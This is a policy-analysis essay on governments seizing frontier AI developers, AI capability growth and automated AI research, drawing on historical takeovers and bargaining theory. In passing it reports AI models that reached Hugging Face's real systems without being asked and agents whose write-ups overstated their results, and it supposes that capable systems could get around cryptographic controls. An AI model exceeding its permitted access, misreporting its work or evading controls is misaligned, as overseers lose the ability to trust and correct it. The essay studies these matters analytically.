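OpenAI's board had the clearest legal authority of anyone who has tried to take control of an AI developer. The six-member nonprofit board governed the company, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, four members voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and to remove Greg Brockman as chairman. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

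Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and Murati tried to bring him back. Late on Sunday, the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back.

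For those five days, the directors had authority over the company, but few of its staff would follow their instructions. ChatGPT kept running, so customers would hardly have noticed. But if researchers had found a dangerous result on the Monday, it is not clear who they would have obeyed. After the five days, three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

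A board may still be able to dismiss a popular chief executive, and OpenAI's might have succeeded with better preparation. The directors gave almost no public explanation and had not prepared the staff, the investors or a lasting successor. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was decisive. Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so almost the whole staff could have left and resumed much the same work within weeks.

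### Railways, steel and atomic energy

The older American takeovers involved industries the government understood better than it understands AI. By late 1917, freight trains bound for the Atlantic ports had jammed the eastern railways. A 1916 law allowed the president to take possession of transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take over most of the country's railways from noon on 28 December. He put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo told the companies' officers to stay at their posts and keep the trains moving. In March 1918, Congress guaranteed the owners a rent based on their average income over three earlier years. McAdoo later replaced the railway presidents with federal managers, but most of these were railway men too.

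The federal takeover of the railroads does not seem to have left a gap in control. McAdoo had real authority over routes, rates and wages, and he raised wages in 1918. Congestion worsened in January, and officials briefly shut factories in the east to save coal, but the cause was severe weather and a backlog that had built up before the takeover. Federal operation lost more than $1 billion in 26 months, and the government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920.

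On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned national strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the company presidents as managers for the government, and production went on. But no statute authorised the seizure, and Truman relied on the general powers of his office. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

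A judge ruled against the seizure on 29 April, and the steelworkers walked out within hours. An appeals court restored the seizure the next day, and the men went back a few days later. On 2 June, the Supreme Court struck the seizure down by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and a strike of 53 days began. The government had held the mills for 55 days without settling the dispute behind the seizure. For the last month it could not impose new terms, because the Supreme Court had barred Sawyer from changing pay or conditions until it ruled.

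Atomic energy differs from the other cases because the government already owned nearly everything, and the question was which part of it would be in charge. The army had built the bomb under General Leslie Groves, and when the war ended in 1945, nobody knew how long it would keep the programme. Scientists who feared military control revolted against a bill favoured by the War Department, and Congress did not pass a law creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission until the summer of 1946. The commission took over on 1 January 1947, about 16 months after Japan's surrender, and the Senate did not confirm its members until April.

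Groves remained in command through those months, but he was reluctant to make commitments that would bind a successor. The staff of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, fell from more than 3,000 to about 1,000. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, left in October 1945. The chemical company DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium works at Hanford, handed them over to General Electric in 1946, and that spring operators shut down one of the three reactors there to preserve it, because radiation was distorting its graphite. The commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, later recalled finding in early 1947 that the United States had perhaps one bomb likely to work. The public, and presumably most foreign governments, believed it had a substantial arsenal.

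The 1946 law gave the commission a near-monopoly of the whole field, which was more complete control than any other authority described here had. Rebuilding the laboratory and testing improved weapons took about another year. The change of control did not cause all of the decline. Many scientists had come only for the war and would have returned to their universities whoever was in charge, although uncertainty about the laboratory's future gave them less reason to stay.

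### How a takeover opens a vacuum

A takeover transfers formal authority at once, but what makes authority effective, such as people willing to carry out orders, transfers more slowly or not at all. If the old controller loses the right to decide before the new one gains the ability, no one has both. The six cases suggest four ways this can happen.

| Case | Staff left or threatened to | Suppliers or customers pulled back | Authority contested in court | New controller lacked the skill |
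|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, 2026 | No | Customers lost access | No, Anthropic complied | Partly; Anthropic built the fix |
| Pentagon designations, 2026 | No | Yes, contractors and agencies | Yes, nine months so far | Not tested |
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Yes, nearly all | Yes, Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Railways, 1917 | No | No | Little; the takeover had a statute behind it | No |
| Steel, 1952 | Strike when the courts wavered | No | Yes, and the government lost | No |
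| Atomic energy, 1945–47 | Yes, about two thirds at Los Alamos | Yes, DuPont | No, but Congress argued for a year | At first |

Whether staff leave depends mostly on whether they have somewhere to go. A railwayman who disliked federal control in 1918 could not easily join another railway, because the government ran nearly all of them. OpenAI's researchers had an offer from a company with the money, the computers and rights to the technology. If a government seized one frontier developer and left the others alone, that developer's researchers could join a competitor, and Californian law, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, would make it easy. Seizing all the American developers at once would remove that option but cause a much larger legal and political fight. Many of the researchers are foreigners, so some would still have offers abroad.

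Suppliers can weaken a new controller even if all the staff stay. A developer that rents its computers depends on a cloud company, which may pause to ask whose instructions to follow and who will pay. A government could compel the cloud company to continue, most obviously through the Defense Production Act. At Hanford, the army had a year's notice of DuPont's departure and found a replacement. OpenAI's directors had no such notice and learned only over a weekend that their main supplier was prepared to become their chief competitor.

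Comparing the railway and steel seizures gives the clearest evidence of how legal authority affects a seizure. In both cases the government acted in wartime to keep an industry running and left the existing managers in place. Wilson had a statute, and a promise of payment followed within three months, so the owners had little to fight over. Truman had neither, and workers went on strike as soon as a judge cast doubt on his authority. A president who seized an AI developer under a law written for other purposes would be nearer to Truman's position. For weeks at least, the staff would take orders from an official whom a court might remove. The 2026 cases suggest that this uncertainty could last far longer than the 55 days it lasted in 1952, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already run for nine months and two courts have reached opposite results on the same facts.

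Only one of the five members of the first Atomic Energy Commission was a physicist. Lack of skill did little harm to the railways or the mills, because McAdoo and Sawyer relied on the managers who were already there. That works only if the managers cooperate, and it leaves the new controller dependent on the people whose judgment it wanted to replace. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 within hours, but it needed Anthropic to build the safeguard that allowed the model to return.

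The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the table suggests. The staff left Los Alamos at the end of a war, OpenAI's board handled its decision badly, and nobody took over Anthropic. The railways show that an abrupt takeover can succeed without a gap in authority if the law is ready, the owners are paid and the workforce has nowhere else to go. None of these conditions would hold at the start of a takeover of a frontier developer in 2026, although a government could prepare for some of them.

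An AI company might survive a walkout better than a weapons laboratory did, because model weights, unlike bombs, don't need assembly or fresh parts. A small crew could keep serving the company's existing models. The company would have more trouble with decisions about the next model, such as whether a training run is safe to continue or whether an odd test result is a warning, and the people best able to judge would have the most job offers. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a walkout will matter less. Authorities could then complete a takeover more easily, and employees would have less power to stop a bad one.

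## Are AI capabilities rising gradually or in jumps?

The more of a developer's research AI systems can do, the easier the developer is to take over and the more dangerous whoever runs it could be. People disagree about whether that share will grow steadily or jump. Steady progress can also look like a jump when it crosses an important threshold or when a developer releases a model it has held back. In 2026, AI capabilities have mostly risen along a steep curve that may be getting steeper, while their effects and what the public sees of them have sometimes jumped.

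### The takeoff debate

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that the climb to superintelligence would be steep but continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money and speed up research. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

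Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, responded to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that inventions have precursors, but noted that the first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and didn't change the world at that point. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no boom, until an AI ended the world in seconds. He thought bureaucracy would keep weaker systems from having much effect. For instance, people could already design a vaccine in a day, and approval took up the remaining time.

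Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how reliably better technology produces a bigger effect. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already answered that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI companies invest directly in it, so their results should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky thinks the chimpanzee case shows that a small change in design can open up many skills at once, and that Christiano's answer misses this.

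Either side can pick examples that suit it, so a count is more useful. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, counted jumps in past technologies in a survey it summarised in 2020. The group extrapolated earlier trends in measures such as bridge span, ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, then calculated how many years of progress a single advance had delivered at once. Ten events delivered more than a century's worth on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a new superconductor in 1987. The group had looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so its sample makes jumps look more common than they are. Still, only about a third of the trends contained a jump of more than a century, and on average a trend had one about every thousand years.

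The survey supports Christiano's view that jumps are unlikely, but it also shows that whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, yet the survey found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI has no agreed unit of ability, and its progress can likewise look sudden on one measure and gradual on another.

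### A steep curve and one disputed step

The best-known measure of AI ability is still the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals needed. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which is seldom true of ordinary office work.

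Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (March 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time in November 2026 at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That is shorter than the 5.5 months Mozilla derived from METR's earlier data. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

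Part of the change may come from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because some older models now scored lower and some recent ones higher. Changing the tasks can therefore move the estimate by about a fifth even when the models stay the same. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as METR's earlier estimate.

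Individual readings matter most for spotting a jump, but they are imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the best public model in METR's spring assessment had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so a model half a year ahead of the trend could easily go unnoticed. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) made a similar point in April about telling acceleration from noise. Reviewers also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

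The research group Epoch AI uses a different measure, an index that combines results from many tests. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since the first of these came out that September, the group reports, the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI says the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. So far, the index shows one increase in the rate of growth, not a sudden jump in the score.

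The best candidate for a leap in 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models' scores could argue for a sudden step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. But METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn also had scores for unreleased models, and these fit a line that has been steeper since October 2025. The LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and thought a mixture fitted quite well, with a step at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's line has no step and grows 1.9 times as fast. There are too few models to decide between the two. If there was a step, it was small enough for careful people to doubt it, and rivals soon had models of similar strength.

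### Small gains with large effects

Scores on particular tests have moved far more abruptly than the indices. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That difference of about 30 points came from the software around the model, so part of a jump in test scores may come from such software rather than from a better model.

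The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. No model had compromised even a small, weakly defended one until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network.

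Gradual improvement can take an AI from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding within a few months. If an attack on a network takes 30 steps and a single failure ends it, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 30th power.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A modest rise in a model's success rate on each step, from 90% to 99%, can take it from nearly always failing a task with dozens of steps to usually completing it. This is the sort of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind, and a model can cross it without a leap in ability. Real models can retry a failed step, which makes the change less sharp. The OpenAI models might also have made a real leap, and scores for how far each model got through the network would help show whether they did.

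The result overstates the danger to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into a well-defended network would therefore take more capable models. But in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, models under test reached Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to, so models can already get into some real networks.

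The inputs to AI show the same pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training run add roughly another threefold gain. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computation more than thirtyfold each year. The combined inputs grew perhaps ten million times in the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Many test scores rise predictably with such inputs, but the paper notes that new abilities also appear unexpectedly.

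### What outsiders see late

Epoch's index and METR's public time horizons cover only publicly available models. According to Metavert, METR estimated in spring that leading companies' internal models had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, when the best public model's was 12. By November, METR had seen scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that their training ended between July and October.

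The longer a developer holds back a model, the larger the jump appears when it is released. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of the graph. At that rate, releasing a model after holding it back for three months would raise the index by about 7 points at once. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so outsiders would see the horizon nearly triple in a day.

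Releasing a model does not fully close the gap between what the company knows about it and what everybody else knows. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, offers a loose guess that AI companies apply something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their models as ordinary users do, and so get more out of the same model.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI makes AI research faster, the gains could feed on themselves. The strongest evidence that this has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's index gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from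 AI. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also had doubts, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the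 acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since money also buys experiments and staff.

Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying they felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the figure is more plausible than it sounds because it could apply to only part of the work. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast. The overall pace then depends more on how much work AI still can't do than on how fast it does the rest.

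OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the trend is only approximate.

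Agent labour has grown much faster than the pace of progress. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that it rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for public models since late 2024. That rate is only about 17% faster, and the two figures cover different periods. People supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pretraining (the main phase of training) said that an agent had suggested important ones.

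Naam thinks benchmarks badly exaggerate what models can do at work. He calculates that agents can handle real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Low figures could still grow fast, but Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly from June to October than those projections predicted.

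Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, DeepMind's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Either something changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu was using the term more loosely than the October findings would justify.

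Agents have done worse when researchers asked them to do the whole job. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected the agents' results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tests are small and models change quickly,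 but the results fit OpenAI's account that people still supply the ideas.

### Could software alone cause an explosion?

If AI eventually does all the research, including choosing what to try, whether progress then accelerates depends on a number that Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought call *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the quality of AI software doubles *r* times. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which increases research effort. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before.

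If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so if the first takes a month, ten take a little over six months. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the last, and the same ten doublings take more than two years. A modest difference in *r* can therefore determine whether growth is explosive or slows down. No laboratory exists where AI does all the work, so nobody has been able to measure *r* under those conditions.

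Davidson and Tom Houlden used this approach in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They guessed that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will produce more than three years of progress at recent rates in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will produce more than ten. The estimates depend on judgments about the initial boost from automation, the value of *r* and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They are also conditional on full automation, which OpenAI's data show has not yet happened.

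The time needed for experiments may slow the rise in AI capabilities. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search among ideas that each take a fixed time to test. If one idea in ten is good, a researcher who spots a good idea 90% of the time and otherwise guesses will choose well 91% of the time. One who spots a good idea only 10% of the time will choose well 19% of the time. The better researcher is 4.8 times as fast, and could never be more than 9 times as fast however rare good ideas became. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. Luuk accepts that testing time slows research least in purely digital fields. AI research is largely digital, though a big training run can still take weeks.

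Forecasters disagree about where this leads, but most have moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) reports that after METR's November report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In a debate, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

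Christiano, who defended the gradual view in 2018, now sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He still expects continuous progress rather than the sudden leap Yudkowsky describes, with gains speeding up as AI automates its own research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). But if superintelligence came that soon, there would be little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he had expected to come first, so the economy would give almost no warning even if progress were continuous.

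### How a jump would first show up

Evaluators who tracked only time horizons would notice a self-sustaining acceleration too late. Suppose the doubling time, now 3.6 months, began to shrink by 11% with each doubling. After a year the horizon would have grown about 15 times instead of 10. That difference, little more than half a doubling, is far inside METR's margin of error for a single model. Evaluators would need many more long tasks, or several measures that moved together, to be sure anything had changed.

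Data from inside the companies would reveal a jump sooner. The most useful data would measure progress with computing held fixed, which separates the effect of better research from that of more computing. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining (roughly, how badly they predict text) has improved over time, and it wants other developers to do the same and to use the results as a measure of pace (thezvi, *AI #196*). Another early sign would be agents succeeding more often at work they now do badly. If their success rate on serving code rose from 25% to 80%, and researchers began to credit them with most of the key ideas, people would no longer be limiting the pace.

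A single leap would be a model that beat a forecast published before its training ended by at least six months of progress, both on tests of judgment and on tests that a computer can mark. Comparing models by when their training ended, rather than by release date, avoids confusing leaps with delays. For thresholds, partial success gives early warning. If a model gets through 25 of an attack's 30 steps, that warning is lost when the test records only a score of zero for the whole attack.

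Most of these figures already exist, but outsiders see them only when a company chooses to share them. OpenAI argues that developers should have to track and publish such indicators. Ajeya Cotra of METR says in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, and better evidence. METR has estimated the speed-up at one company in one month. Repeating this estimate every quarter for the three leading American developers would show within a few quarters whether the speed-up was still growing.

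## Why would the speed of capability gains change the answer?

A government can negotiate patiently if it expects to keep its power over AI developers, but if it expects to lose that power within months, it may act while it still can, even if both sides would have preferred a deal. Political scientists developed this reasoning to explain wars, and much of it also applies to governments and AI companies.

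### Why rational states sometimes fight

War destroys things, so two states that agree on how it would probably end should settle on similar terms and avoid the damage. Suppose they dispute land worth 100, one has a 60% chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker 30, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 to war.

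Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational leaders fight wars. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, so they can't agree on how a war would turn out. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to war, but one will later have an incentive to break it and nobody can stop it.

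A commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. The rising state would gladly promise to stay generous, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that as Russia grew stronger, it could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

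In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. A side that is about to grow stronger can make up for a small shift with concessions now, but not a large one, because it can hand over only so much at once and the other side has no reason to believe its promises about the future.

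Courts can enforce many promises between American companies and their government, so the problem is milder than it is between states, which have no court above them. But Powell notes that one Congress cannot bind the next, so the government's own promises may not last. A company's promises may not last either if officials come to depend on its systems so heavily that they dare not enforce a contract.

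### A government and a developer

This example illustrates the logic and is not a forecast. Full control over a developer is worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so permanent control is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. In any period, the government can attempt a forced takeover, which lowers its payoff by 3. If it succeeds, it has full control for good, and if it fails, it has none. If it does not try, the developer decides how much control to concede in that period, and it concedes no more than it must to prevent a takeover.

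The government now has a 70% chance of seizing the developer successfully, so acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4. Suppose a capability jump will cut that chance to 40% by the next period, perhaps because government agencies will by then rely too much on the developer's models to risk an interruption. A takeover would then be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, and the developer could prevent it with concessions worth 1 in total. The most the developer can add now is one period of full control, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the government seizes the developer.

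If the government's chance will fall only to 67%, a takeover next period will still be worth 3.7. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.33, more than the 4 from a takeover now, so the two sides bargain. The developer has to concede about two thirds of the control in the current period. The government breaks even on waiting if its chance falls to about 63.3%, a drop of about 6.7 points.

The seizure in the first case is wasteful. The government expects 4 from it and the developer expects 3 (a 30% chance of keeping everything), for a total of 7 out of 10. An equal, permanent split would give each side 5. Both would accept it if they could rely on it, but one period later the government could get only 1 by force, so the developer could cut the government's share from 5 to 1.

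If the same fall from 70% to 40% comes in ten steps of 3 points, none of them has to trigger a seizure, because each is smaller than the break-even fall. The break-even fall also grows along the way, from 6.7 points to 9.7, because a takeover becomes less attractive as its chance of success drops. The developer concedes 67% of the control to the government in the first period, 64% in the second, and so on down to 40% in the tenth. The government's power then stops falling, so the developer no longer has to compensate it for the next loss, and the government's share drops to 10%. Gradual change therefore makes a peaceful outcome possible, but it doesn't protect the government's influence.

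Negotiating more often does not help much if the developer sets the terms. If the two sides bargain once a year, the government tolerates a fall of up to 6.7 points a year. If they bargain every month, the developer has only a month's control to offer each time, so the government tolerates a fall of only about half a point a month, or a little over 6 points a year. Ten falls of 3 points each are therefore safe if they happen a year apart, but not if they happen a month apart.

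### Changing the assumptions

The example gives the developer everything the two sides save by avoiding a takeover. Fearon's model does the same by having the rising side make the demands, but in Powell's the declining side makes the offers. If the government made the offers, then once its chance had dropped to 40% it could hold out for 4 rather than 1, because the developer could expect only 6 from resisting. Waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the government would no longer seize unless its chance fell to about 33%. A government that is good at ordinary bargaining can therefore tolerate a much larger jump.

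The cost of a takeover matters as well. The table keeps the other numbers from the original example.

| Cost of a takeover | Value of acting now | Fall in the chance of success that triggers a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | More than 4.4 points |
| 3 | 4 | More than 6.7 points |
| 5 | 2 | More than 8.9 points |
| 6 | 1 | No fall is large enough |

If a takeover costs 6, the developer can always match its value by conceding full control for a single period. Staff who would leave, courts that might reverse the seizure and owners who must receive compensation all raise this cost, which makes bargaining safer.

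The cost of watching a developer can push a government to act even if its power isn't falling. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose the government in the example has to spend more than 0.3 per period on inspectors and secure facilities to keep its chance at 70%. If a takeover would end that expense, no deal will satisfy both sides.

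A government that does not see its power falling will not act. If it believes that its chance will stay at 70%, waiting seems worth up to 4.6, but it is worth at most 1.9. By the time the government discovers the mistake, a takeover is worth only 1. A developer that expects a jump therefore has a reason to hide it.

But secrecy can also make the government act without cause. Suppose officials think that their chance will either stay at 70% or drop to 40%, and cannot tell which. They will seize the developer if they put the probability of the drop above about 22%. At 25%, they would seize it even though their chance would have stayed at 70% three times out of four. A developer that lets officials see its progress gives up the chance to surprise them, but protects itself from seizure based on suspicion.

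If the developer expected a sudden clampdown, it might move first by copying its weights to a foreign data centre, publishing them, or bringing forward a release. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Suppose control of the developer is worth 10, and a government takeover would succeed 80% of the time if it came as a surprise but only 20% of the time if the developer had prepared. Moving first is then worth 6. If a takeover costs the government 3 and preparing for one costs the developer 2, the advantage of moving first exceeds their combined costs, and no peaceful arrangement is stable.

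Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. Even in 1914, when European leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking first, he finds no sign that they reasoned this way. He thinks this advantage mainly makes other disputes harder to settle. For AI, this suggests that officials who value surprise, as they seemed to when they issued the June export order, make developers more nervous in every later negotiation.

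The things the two sides bargain over can also change their relative power. A permit for a huge data centre or access to classified data strengthens the developer in the next round, much as strategic land strengthens an army. Powell reports Fearon's result that such concessions never lead to war if each small one shifts the balance only slightly. A concession that shifts it abruptly, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war. If fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake, Powell calculates that the shift must be at least 11 points to make war certain. In AI, a single training run that crosses an important threshold could cause a similarly abrupt shift.

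### Would a stake make the promise credible?

A developer could solve the commitment problem by giving the government something the developer can't take back. In the example, the government would be satisfied with full control in the current period and a third of the control in every later period, since 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4. A lasting ownership stake could provide this if it came with enough votes or veto rights. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the administration would be far too small.

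Fearon points out that a rising state may even want to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A developer could give a government agency a secure working copy of each new model, so that officials gained abilities as fast as the company. That would keep the government's chance of success from falling, which may be worth more to it than shares in the company.

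How well a stake in the developer works depends on why the government is losing power. Shareholders can enforce their rights if the developer is becoming rich and indispensable but still obeys the courts, whereas a developer that is becoming able to defy the state can ignore its shareholders too. Physical controls, such as Bostrom's shared cryptographic keys, would probably last longer than legal rights, but a sufficiently capable system might get around those controls as well.

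### Rival states

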